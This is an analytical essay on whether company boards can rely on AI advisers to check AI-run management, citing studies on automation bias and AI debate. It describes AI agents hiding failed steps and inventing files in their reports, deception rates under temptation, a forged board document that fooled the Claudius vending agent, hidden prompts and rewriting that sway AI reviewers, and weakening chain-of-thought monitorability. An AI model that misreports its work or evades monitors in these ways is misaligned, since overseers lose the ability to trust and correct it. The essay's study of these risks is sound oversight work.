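The provider may also have a commercial reason to neglect the adviser. The vendor described earlier earns $5 million a year from Alder's managing agents and $50,000 from the board's adviser, so it has little reason to make the adviser good at finding faults in the agents. If it also provides the model, it decides which of the model's abilities to test and improve, and it can work on making the agents' reports more persuasive instead. The directors would have trouble noticing, because the adviser's weakness at finding faults would look like an ordinary product flaw.

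Using management's provider for the board's adviser also has advantages. The provider sells to many companies, and if it were caught hiding its agents' faults from one board, the others might stop trusting it. Anthropic itself published the embarrassing details of Project Vend. The provider also knows better than anyone how its own models fail. Hiring an adviser from a competitor removes one conflict of interest but can create another, since the competitor might win Alder's $5 million contract if management's agents look bad. Its adviser might therefore raise too many alarms, like the second speaker in Sanesi and Vaccari's model, who invents problems.

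### When the agents are not making a mistake

The formula for false agreement covers honest mistakes, in which both systems try to judge a claim correctly and sometimes fail together, but not deliberate deception. An agent that deceives the board has judged the claim correctly and reports the opposite, so its own error rate is irrelevant. The outcome depends only on whether the adviser accepts the false claim, and the agent can choose which false claims to make.

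In the first example, an adviser whose errors were unrelated to the agents' caught 90 of their 100 honest mistakes. It would accept 100 of the 1,000 false claims. If the agents learn what those 100 have in common, perhaps that they concern long contracts in a foreign language, they can make only false claims of that kind. The adviser will then catch none of them, although the error correlation is still zero.

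Sharing a model makes it much easier for management's agents to get a misleading paper past the board's adviser. Before sending the paper to the board, the agents could show it to another copy of the adviser's model and revise it until the copy had no objections. They could drift into deception without being told to, like the models in *Moloch's Bargain*. If the adviser came from a different provider, they would have no exact copy to test papers on, but they could still learn its weak points from its past questions, if management can read them.

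## Can the adviser be independent if management supplies its data?

An adviser that gets all its data from management can't reach independent conclusions, even if it reasons independently. It can work for the directors, run on a different model from management's agents and make no mistakes, and still tell the board that Brook's largest customer will stay, because every fact it received supported that conclusion. Records held by banks, customers and other outsiders can solve part of this problem. They are good evidence of whether somebody paid or what a contract says, but a poor guide to what a customer will do next.

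### From a remark to a briefing

Suppose the hunch about Brook began in September, when the customer's purchasing manager told Alder's head of sales that a rival had offered cheaper pumps. In December, the adviser's briefing tells the directors that the customer will probably renew. By then, management has had several chances to influence that forecast.

The remark becomes data only if somebody records it. The head of sales might leave it out of the visit notes because it came up over coffee, or because a written warning would look awkward later. AI agents record more of what they do, but they still depend on the information they receive. Claudius, the agent from Project Vend, also ran a vending machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, which had no sensors or door locks. The reporter Joanna Stern describes in an article carried by To Vima how she stocked the machine and logged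 its contents by hand, so Claudius relied on her entries to know what was in stock.

Management then chooses which of the existing records to give the adviser. Brook's sales to the customer may have risen in each of the last three years while monthly orders have fallen since the summer. An adviser that gets only the annual totals sees steady growth. Diligent's AI Board Member and Kazakhstan's SKAI have the same weakness, since both work largely from documents their companies provide.

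Management's wording can also mislead the adviser. For example, "the customer may look at other suppliers" can become "the customer is carrying out a routine supplier review". *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), a test of how well AI detects financial misinformation, describes how tiny edits can turn a possibility into a certainty, or a sequence of events into cause and effect, while the text still reads smoothly. If management reports that orders fell because of a price rise, when they only fell after it, the adviser may conclude that a small discount will bring them back.

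A stated recommendation can also sway the adviser. *Fin-Bias* (2026) includes a case in which a Llama 3 model read an analyst's report and repeated the analyst's investment rating. Without the rating in the report, the model chose a different one and reasoned more independently. This is a single example with an old model, but it suggests an easy precaution. Alder's board could have someone delete management's recommendation before the adviser assesses the deal.

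Even a level 3 adviser, which can query source data, can search only the systems someone has connected. If it can search Brook's ledger and contracts but not the sales team's email, it will find prompt payments, a valid contract and no sign of a rival offer. The board can't tell from that result whether the email contained no warning or the adviser couldn't search it, so every briefing should list the systems the adviser searched and the ones it couldn't reach.

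### How a sound adviser goes wrong

A small calculation shows how much selection alone can mislead the adviser. Suppose the files contain ten signs of whether the customer will stay, such as its payment record, the visit notes and its monthly orders. Each sign is favorable 80% of the time if the customer is going to stay and 40% of the time if it is going to leave. The signs are otherwise unrelated, and the adviser initially considers the customer equally likely to stay or leave.

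Six of the ten signs are favorable, and management passes on only those. Each favorable sign doubles the odds that the customer will stay (0.8 / 0.4), so six of them bring the odds to 64 to 1, a probability of more than 98%. Each unfavorable sign divides the odds by three (0.2 / 0.6), so the missing four would have divided them by 81. With all ten signs, the odds are 64 to 81, a probability of 44%.

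The customer brings in $8 million of Brook's $20 million profit. Based on the selected facts, Alder can expect Brook to earn about $19.9 million a year, so the price is about ten times profit. Based on all the facts, Alder can expect $15.5 million, so the price is nearly thirteen times profit.

Nothing in the file was false, and the adviser calculated correctly from what it had, but it mistakenly treated the six signs as the complete set. An adviser that knew a complete file has ten could ask for the other four, or could treat their absence as bad news, as Easterbrook's car buyer does. The board can also decide in advance what the adviser will see, for example by requiring monthly orders for every customer that accounts for more than 10% of profit. Such a rule leaves management less room to choose what to show, because nobody knows when the board makes it whether those orders will rise or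 fall.

### Writing for machine readers

Companies began adjusting their writing to software long before chatbots. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) estimated how many of the readers of a company's SEC filing were machines by counting downloads from internet addresses that fetched filings in batches. Companies that could expect more machine readers wrote filings that were easier for software to parse. The number of downloads by other readers was not linked to how easily software could parse a filing.

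In 2011, the researchers Loughran and McDonald published lists of words that sound negative in a financial document, and trading software came to rely on them. Companies with many machine readers then started to avoid the words on the new lists. They made no comparable change in their use of words from an older Harvard dictionary, which human readers had known for years, according to the study's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Managers at these companies also spoke in more positive and excited voices on calls with investors, presumably because software analyzes calls too.

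A language model reads whole sentences, so avoiding a list of words won't mislead it for long, but companies can exploit other weaknesses. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some now draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down bad news. Bradford Levy of the University of Chicago sets this as a class exercise. His students may not rewrite a filing, but they can reorder its sections, which matters because some models give less weight to the middle of a long document. Another group of students then tries to undo the bias. Alder's directors could try this too, by having the adviser read the sixty pages several times in different orders and comparing the results.

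Some adaptation of company reports to AI readers helps everybody. USTP's *Study* found that annual reports published as web pages appeared in ChatGPT's answers three times as often as those published as PDFs, and that the answers were more accurate.

Most experiments on swaying AI readers come from scientific peer review. A reviewer's job resembles the adviser's, because both judge material written by someone who wants their approval. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) built a system that rewrote papers to get better reviews from an AI reviewer. It could change the abstract, the discussion and the framing, but not the data, figures, equations or results. It used the reviewer's comments on each version to revise the paper again, for up to eight rounds.

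Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and about three quarters of the papers gained at least a full point. Changing a paper's story raised its score much more than polishing its sentences. The researchers describe AI reviewers as "easier to impress than to convince". Emphasizing a paper's strengths reliably helped, while arguing away its weaknesses often backfired. The reviewers tended to mistake a discussion of a limitation for a solution to it. At Alder, a confident page headed "Managing customer concentration" might satisfy the adviser without making the customer more likely to stay.

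The reviewers in these tests were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, all well behind today's best models, and good writing impresses human directors too. The rewriting system could also consult the reviewer after every draft, an advantage that a board can deny to management. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) allowed only one rewrite, based on one earlier review, and scores rose by just 0.45 points. The two studies used different research papers and reviewers, so the difference between their results is weak evidence, but it supports keeping the adviser's comments from whoever drafts the board papers.

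Authors can also hide text in a document that tells an AI reader to be favorable. Baumann and colleagues note that most conferences ban this and reject the papers they catch. The effects vary, and when *Beyond Imitation* (2026) planted such text in 50 rejected papers, some AI review systems hardly changed their scores by some measures. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a shift from these crude instructions to changes that look like normal writing. The second method is harder for a board to deal with, because a flattering summary doesn't prove bad faith the way a hidden instruction does once somebody finds it.

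Directors should read the adviser's individual concerns as well as its verdict. AI reviewers in *BadScientist* (2025) often noticed integrity problems in fabricated papers but recommended acceptance anyway. Numerical scores are not a safe alternative, because *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (2025) concludes that a company could more than double its reported earnings while lowering its score on models meant to detect fraud.

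AI readers may change what companies disclose. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* examined companies covered by financial analysts with technical backgrounds, who are more likely to use AI. After ChatGPT appeared, these companies issued fewer earnings and other forecasts than similar companies did, a drop equal to 19.8% of the average rate. The paper suggests that AI sometimes invents information about a company that has said nothing, which makes the silence less conspicuous, but acknowledges that other causes may have contributed. If this explanation is right, an adviser that fills gaps with plausible estimates makes it easier for management to leave them. When the papers on Brook contain no renewal forecast, the adviser should report that it is missing instead of supplying one.

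### When agents report on their own work

Under AI-run management, the system that writes the board papers is often reporting on its own work. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how AI agents report on work that fails. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in which something was broken or missing, such as the tool for opening a file, and did not encourage the models to lie. They counted a final report as deceptive if it made the work look more successful than the full record of the agent's actions showed.

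When the model Kimi K2 couldn't open the file, it gave an answer without mentioning the problem 97.5% of the time. GPT-4.1, which did best on this task, failed to mention it in 27.5% of cases. Several models also wrote a file themselves and presented it as the one they had failed to download. This should worry a board with a level 3 adviser, because the invented file would be among the source data. If Alder's agents couldn't obtain Brook's customer contract and wrote a plausible one, the adviser could open it, compare it with the board papers and report that everything matched.

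Strict output formats made such behavior much more common. Board papers often have a strict format too, with a box for every figure, and an agent may fill in a box it should have left blank. A template with a space for "could not obtain" might help. Telling the agents to be honest would probably not be enough, since Guo and colleagues found that prompt changes reduced the problem only a little.

Newer models have not solved this problem. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,532 tasks, each with a neutral version and a version that tempted the model to deceive. The temptation could be a reward for success, a penalty for failure, a gap in the checks or a conflict between two goals. The table shows how often four of the models deceived in two of the three types of task. The long tasks are the closest to running a company, because new facts arrived along the way and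 the agent had to correct its earlier reports.

| Model | Reporting on tool use, neutral | Reporting on tool use, with temptation | Long tasks, neutral | Long tasks, with temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2% | 36.8% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% | 36.0% | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% | 54.8% | 3.1% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8% | 80.6% | 21.7% | 99.5% |

A board that tested Grok 4.5 only under calm conditions would have thought it very honest. In the reports on tool use, rewards usually led to the most deception and threats to the least. So what the company rewards agents for may matter more than whether it punishes them for bad results. If Alder's agents get credit for each deal the board approves, the directors have created the condition with the greater risk of deception.

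Across all tasks with a temptation, models deceived in 72.7% of finance and organizational management tasks and 37.2% of software engineering tasks. Xu and colleagues suggest that software tests make false claims easy to expose, whereas checking a financial claim requires combining evidence from many steps. Not every model fits the pattern, since Claude Opus 5 deceived more often in coding than in its reports on tool use. Still, the pattern gives the board a reason to make claims checkable where it can. "Brook's largest customer ordered 412 pumps in October" is easier to test than "the relationship remains strong".

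Obvious temptations can make a model less likely to deceive. When the researchers combined four temptations in the reporting tasks, Claude Opus 5 deceived in 19.3% of cases, compared with 58.7% when they used only a reward, because it refused the task more often. An ordinary sales target may therefore be riskier than an obvious invitation to cheat. All these rates come from fictional tasks designed to tempt the models, so they don't measure how often agents mislead real companies. The scoring also relied on an AI judge, although it agreed with human reviewers on 97 of 100 sampled cases.

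### The forged board document

People can deceive AI agents as easily as agents can deceive them. At The Wall Street Journal, nearly 70 journalists could message the AI agent Claudius, and one cited an invented company rule to persuade it to stop charging. Anthropic then ended the giveaway by bringing in a newer model and an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash.

The investigations reporter Katherine Long responded by showing Claudius a PDF purporting to prove that the business was a Delaware public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's employees. She also showed it notes of a board meeting that had never taken place, which said the board had suspended Seymour's powers of approval and all for-profit vending. Claudius passed this on to Seymour. After the two agents discussed it, Seymour accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

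Anthropic and Andon Labs thought the long conversation might have overfilled the model's context window, and Anthropic said the model had fewer safeguards than its public models. A stronger model might well have been more suspicious, but even close reading can't detect a perfect forgery, because it contains the same words as a genuine document. The agents needed to check where the papers came from. A customer who wanted free snacks had supplied them, and a message to Andon Labs, which had set up the business, would have exposed them as fake. A search of Delaware's company register probably would have too.

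Alder's adviser could also receive a forgery, perhaps a letter in which Brook's customer promises to renew. If the letter arrives as a PDF in management's folder, its letterhead and signature prove very little. The adviser, or preferably a director, should confirm the promise with the customer, using contact details that didn't come from the letter or from management.

### Logs and written reasoning as evidence

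An agent's logs could expose many of these false reports. Guo and colleagues set up the failures themselves, so they knew what an honest report would have to mention. Alder's directors won't know in advance what went wrong, but they can find out from a log that keeps the error message from a failed tool. The adviser could see from such a log that the agents never obtained the contract they cite.

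An AI agent's own record of what it bought can be false. Vendo, the Fortune conference's buying agent, recorded purchases it hadn't made. A log is much better evidence if the purchasing system creates an entry whenever an order goes out. It is better still if the system immediately copies each entry to a store that neither the agents nor the managers can edit, so nobody can delete inconvenient entries before the adviser sees them.

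A genuine log can still contain a false statement. Claudius told one journalist that it had left cash for her beside the vending machine, and Stern found her looking for it. The log would prove that Claudius had sent the message, but the message was false because Claudius is software and can't leave cash. Likewise, a log can show that Alder's agents received Brook's October order figures, but not that the figures were right.

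Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and this text could be even more revealing. An adviser might find a line in which an agent considers mentioning the rival's offer and decides against it. But boards shouldn't count on finding such lines. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, and the accompanying paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

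In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about written reasoning. They found that better basic training lets models reason well without writing anything down, and that later training can make them better at controlling what they write. An incriminating statement in an agent's written reasoning is therefore strong evidence against the agent, but the absence of one is only weak evidence in its favor.

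In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that ordinary monitoring will work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. An AI adviser can keep up with their speed, but it can't review reasoning that was never recorded.

### Records outside management's control

The best reply to these problems is that management doesn't hold all the evidence. Banks have records of what customers paid, and customers keep their own copies of contracts. If Alder's agents invented $3 million of sales, they could alter the company's ledger, but the bank would have no record of the payments. The table applies this to the purchase of Brook.

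| Question | Outside record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the customer pay Brook's invoices? | Statements from Brook's bank | Whether it will keep buying |
| Does the contract renew automatically? | The customer's copy of the contract | Whether the customer will cancel first |
| Have orders fallen since the summer? | The customer's purchase records | Why they fell |
| Were last year's accounts broadly right? | The auditor's report and working papers | This year's results and the forecast |
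| Is Brook under investigation? | The regulator's files, where they are open | Problems that nobody has reported |

Nearly everything in the middle column is about the past or a document. The board's hardest question, whether the customer will stay, depends on a decision the customer may not have made yet. A director could call and ask, but the customer might promise nothing or use the question to demand a discount. The call could also reveal a confidential deal. Outside records are also poor evidence of why Alder's managers chose Brook over another target, or what they knew when they wrote the forecast. The internal logs, despite their faults, remain the best evidence on those questions.

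To count as independent, a record must also reach the adviser without passing through management. A bank statement that Alder's finance chief forwards as a PDF is no safer than Long's board minutes, but one that the bank sends directly to the adviser is much harder to fake. Some outside records are still based on information from management. An auditor examines accounts that management has prepared and relies partly on its explanations, and a regulator's files may consist mainly of the company's own filings. If Alder's agents gave all of them the same wrong figure, the adviser could find several sources that match only because they all relied on those agents.

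Outside evidence can even reduce what management discloses. *When Public Signals Backfire* models an informed party that decides whether to disclose what it knows to somewhat naive listeners, who also see a public signal related to the truth. If the signal is favorable, the listeners interpret silence more generously, so a party with bad news can safely keep quiet. In a laboratory experiment, people disclosed less as the signal became more favorable, and listeners could end up knowing less than without the signal.

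The loss was greatest when the signal was moderately related to the truth. A report of rising demand for pumps is such a signal. It gives some evidence about Brook's prospects and could make Alder's directors relax about the missing renewal forecast, but it gives little evidence about this one customer. The customer's own order records bear much more directly on whether it will renew, so they are more useful to the board than any amount of good news about the industry.

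## Do directors judge better with two AI systems, or defer to both?

People seem to judge better with two AI systems when the systems argue opposite sides and can show their evidence. When several systems agree on something false, people often give up their own correct view. The participants in these experiments were mostly students, online workers and doctors. None were real company directors, and no experiment tested a working board with one AI system from management and another of its own.

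The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two forms of it, following bad advice and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. At Alder, if management's agents and the board's adviser both report that Brook's largest customer will renew, the directors may stop asking about it. If the two systems disagree, the directors must choose between analyses they may be unable to check.

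### How readily people defer to AI

A director who can't tell whether the customer will stay can say so and ask to postpone the vote. AI advice can discourage such admissions, as in the research that Ferreira and Li cite. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. Some could consult a language model, but the researchers chose questions that the model almost always got wrong.

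In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people with AI. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with AI only 9.2%. So some people with AI must have dropped answers they would have got right without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

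In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. These incentives raised the rate of correct answers from 7% to 14%, which was still only about half the rate of people without AI.

Answering film trivia is very different from deciding on an acquisition, and a board would soon drop an adviser that was nearly always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when the AI is usually right.

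Studies of professionals give mixed results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Correct suggestions probably improved accuracy, so these drops overstate the harm from wrong suggestions compared with having no AI.

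Pathologists seemed much harder to sway. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated whether the share of tumor cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI estimate. They switched to the AI's side of that threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments, 38 times from right to wrong and 29 times from wrong to right. The harmful switches were about 7% of all assessments, including those where the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so this figure isn't comparable with the radiologists' figures. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

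Expertise in the task may explain part of the difference between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four had tested experts on their own kind of work, and the other studies that tested such experts also found weaker evidence of bias. A director who used to run a pump factory may therefore be less prone to this bias when judging an order book than a retired finance chief judging a customer relationship in an unfamiliar trade.

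People also seem to defer less on questions of value. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 participants, some of whom decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Neither talking to ChatGPT-5.5 nor talking to another person changed how much they gave. Deciding how much risk Alder should take may be more like that choice than like answering film trivia.

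### When the systems agree

A group of AI advisers can be more persuasive than one. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to predict things about strangers, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, would commit another crime or would want a second date. Participants made a prediction, saw the predictions of one, three or five AI advisers, and then made a final choice. Each adviser was right 70% of the time.

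The table shows how often people with three advisers kept their correct first answer when most of the advisers were wrong.

| Task | All three advisers agreed | One adviser dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Repeat offending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

One dissenting adviser made people far more likely to keep a correct answer. But agreement helped people who started out wrong. On the income task, they corrected 90% of their answers when all three advisers were right, compared with 46% when one dissented. Three advisers raised overall accuracy on that task from 70.6% to 73.7%, while five did no better than one.

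It is sensible to trust advisers more when they agree, because agreement is usually some evidence that they are right. But it is a mistake to treat agreement as proof, especially when the advisers run on models that share many of their errors. The experiment had no condition with exactly two advisers, so it can't show how strongly a pair would sway a board. It does suggest that a director who suspects the customer is leaving would find it hard to keep that view when two AI systems both expect a renewal.

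### When the systems disagree

Disagreement makes people more skeptical of good advice as well as bad. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), online workers decided whether film reviews were positive or negative with the help of an AI recommendation. In the first two experiments, with 428 and 516 people, participants who also saw a second opinion on every review followed the AI's wrong recommendations less often, but they also rejected more of its correct ones. In the first experiment they took longer, and their accuracy didn't change significantly.

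The effect was similar whether the researchers said the second opinion came from another person or another AI. Participants reacted mainly to its content. So directors may weigh an AI adviser's objections the same way they would a human consultant's, but frequent objections could make them doubt management even when management is right.

If directors can't check either analysis, they may choose the one that sounds better. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read a debate between two AI systems about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers kept the facts of the story the same but rewrote one side's arguments to make them longer, fill them with jargon, include a logical fallacy or rely on an early piece of information. On average, the rewrites moved verdicts 8.6 percentage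 points toward the rewritten side, whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary jargon may have less effect.

Participants also named the true culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but only 41% of the time when it spoke second. Management usually speaks first at a board meeting, so the same effect there would be worrying. But Liu and colleagues used only four stories and kept the order the same within each one, so the side accusing the culprit may have had an easier case in the two stories where it spoke first.

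A rough calculation shows how directors' habits can waste a good adviser's work. Suppose Alder's board papers contain 100 false claims over several years, and the directors would notice 30 of them unaided. They get an adviser from a different model family, which catches 67 and accepts the other 33, as in the earlier example. When both systems accept a claim, the directors check it less carefully and notice only one false claim in ten, or about three of the 33.

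If the directors side with the adviser on half of the 67 it catches, they stop about 37 false claims in total, slightly more than before. If they side with it on only a third, they stop about 25 and would have been better off without it, even though the adviser is just as able.

### When two AI systems argue before a judge

The best evidence that directors would judge better with two AI systems comes from research on debate. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a less capable judge decides between them. They hoped this would let people supervise systems that know more than they do, because a lie should be harder to defend than to expose.

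Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested the idea with questions about science fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. Each question had one correct answer and one plausible wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo that could read the story each argued for a different answer over three rounds. They could quote the story, and a tool marked which quotes were genuine.

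In a study by Khan and colleagues, human judges picked the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate between two AI systems, compared with 60% without any help. When a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, judges were right 78% of the time.

This setup is fairly close to Alder's. Directors can't read all the source data, but a level 3 adviser can, so it could quote the email in which the head of sales worried about the renewal. A level 1 adviser wouldn't have that email. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotes, a debater could invent a different story.

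In tests with AI judges, verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as a single adviser did. If this also holds for people, a board that hears only from management's AI will judge worse as that AI becomes more persuasive, whereas a board that hears two opposing systems may judge better.

Later experiments have found smaller benefits. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with either mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used claims about unfamiliar technologies in experiments with 507 people in total. In the table, "before" means before the judge saw the AI's arguments, except in the first row, which compares separate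 conditions with and without AI.

| Experiment | One AI adviser, before and after | Two opposing AI systems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60%, 78% | 60%, 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4%, 60.0% | 63.2%, 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3%, 48.8% | 41.3%, 57.6% |

The single adviser in these experiments had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time, so it was more dangerous than an honest adviser that sometimes errs. When Rahman and colleagues' adviser argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned that answer about half the time. A board that hears only from an agent determined to win approval could face a similar risk.

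The last row is less impressive than it looks. The debate group started ten points below the single-adviser group and below the 50% expected from tossing a coin, and it finished only about eight points above that 50%. Unlike the debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment, these debaters had no hidden text to quote from.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that early experiments by Parrish and colleagues often found no benefit from debate on hard reading questions. In their review of the research, Carro and colleagues report that when the debaters know nothing the judge doesn't, debate doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. So giving the adviser access to source data may matter more than holding a debate.

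The benefit may also shrink over time, because Alder's agents will probably improve faster than its directors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study that compared four ways for a weaker party to oversee a stronger one. Debate did best, but all four succeeded less often as the stronger party improved.

### How a boardroom differs from the laboratory

Directors can't check an AI adviser's recommendations against a list of correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a language model that argued for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been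 wrong. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

Directors get some feedback, but it arrives late. They may learn in the spring that Brook's customer has left, but may need years to find out whether the purchase was good. They will never learn what would have happened to the deals they rejected. They may therefore learn little about when to trust an adviser, even after long experience with it.

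Most proposals that reach a board are probably sound, too, whereas in debate experiments each side is usually right half the time. Suppose 90 of 100 proposals at Alder are good, and the directors judge each debate as accurately as Khan and colleagues' judges did, without allowing for management's good record. They would reject about nine of the ten bad proposals, but also about 11 good ones. With the 57.6% accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment, they would reject about six bad proposals and 38 good ones. Directors can avoid many of these mistaken rejections by demanding stronger evidence before they reject a proposal, but they will then stop fewer bad ones.

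Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, used a more realistic mix of right and wrong AI answers. They gave 192 people four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The AI's own answer was right on three of the four, and participants knew that it was usually right. Half the participants read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before they questioned the AI.

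Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone would have scored 75%. Reading both sides helped on the questions the AI got wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. The benefit to a board may be larger than the average suggests, since a board mainly needs help with the rare proposal that is badly wrong.

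Directors also have little time. People in Rahman and colleagues' experiment spent about 11 minutes on each claim. If the sixty pages on Brook contain 40 important claims, debating them all at that rate would take more than seven hours. The directors would have to choose two or three, and the customer's renewal should be one of them.

Directors also decide as a group, but in a study by Carro and colleagues, discussion did not make groups more accurate. Small groups discussed a debate after each member had judged it, and accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. The researchers also combined individual verdicts without discussion, by a vote that gave more weight to confident judges. The groups' decisions were then right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before they saw the debate. The participants were strangers who talked for at most ten minutes, with no chief executive present.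 Directors who know one another's expertise might discuss a proposal more usefully, or might be more reluctant to disagree.

Personal liability gives directors a much stronger reason to be careful than ten cents a question. It could make them check the AI's work or want two AI approvals on file in case shareholders sue, much as some companies used pay consultants to justify high pay. How much such approvals would protect them is a legal question. None of these experiments shows which effect liability would have on directors.

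### What can reduce deference

The easiest remedy is for directors to write down their own view before they see either system's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding first reduces overreliance on AI. But Lu and colleagues note that such measures can also make people reject good advice, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) adds that the measures take effort.

Deciding first also does little to keep directors from deferring to advisers that agree. Everyone in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment answered before seeing any advice, but on the income task they still abandoned 79% of their correct answers when all three advisers agreed on a wrong one. A medical trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes, found that AI improved diagnosis whether doctors used it for a first or a second opinion. The order may therefore matter less than supporters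 of deciding first hope. Still, if directors write down their views first, the chair has a record of who had doubts about Brook before the AI reassured them.

The debate experiments give some support for having the adviser argue against the proposal, provided the directors also hear a reply. An adviser that always argues against proposals and is never answered resembles the single adviser that made judges slightly worse in two of the three experiments. The board papers make the initial case for the proposal, but management should also get to answer the adviser's specific objections. The directors should know that the adviser was assigned its side, so that they don't mistake its criticism for its own assessment.

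The two systems could also narrow their disagreement to something a director can check. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* found that a method for reducing a complex dispute to a few simpler points raised the accuracy of weaker judges by 12.9% on average. At Alder, "Is Brook worth $200 million?" might become "Did the customer order fewer pumps in October than in June?" Liu and colleagues' detective stories offer a little more support. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Those who cited evidence may just have been more careful readers, so telling directors to look at the evidence might not help as much.

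Checking also has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer of the mistakes when a correction took extra effort. The adviser should link each important claim to the exact line of the contract or order book, so a director can open it during the meeting. However, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research in which people trusted an answer more when it had citations, even if the citations supported it poorly. At least one director should therefore open the link and read the line for each claim that decides the vote.

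## What does company law allow directors to see, delegate and rely on?

In Delaware, directors may examine nearly all of a company's records and delegate nearly all the work of running it, but they can't hand over their board seats or their duty to oversee management. It is still unclear how far the law protects directors who rely on an AI adviser. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that more than two thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered in the state. Suppose Alder is also registered there, so Delaware's rules on directors apply to it wherever it makes its pumps.

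### Who may run the company

Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets a board manage the business itself or have others manage it under the board's direction. It doesn't require those others to be human, so Alder can probably let AI agents set prices and choose suppliers. The same rule gives the board authority over management's systems, so a majority of the directors can order the chief technology officer to connect their adviser to the ledgers and logs.

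Section 141(b) requires every director to be human, and section 141(c) allows only directors on board committees. A Delaware company therefore couldn't do what Kazakhstan's Samruk-Kazyna did and give an AI system a board seat and a vote. An AI adviser may still attend meetings, answer questions and write papers.

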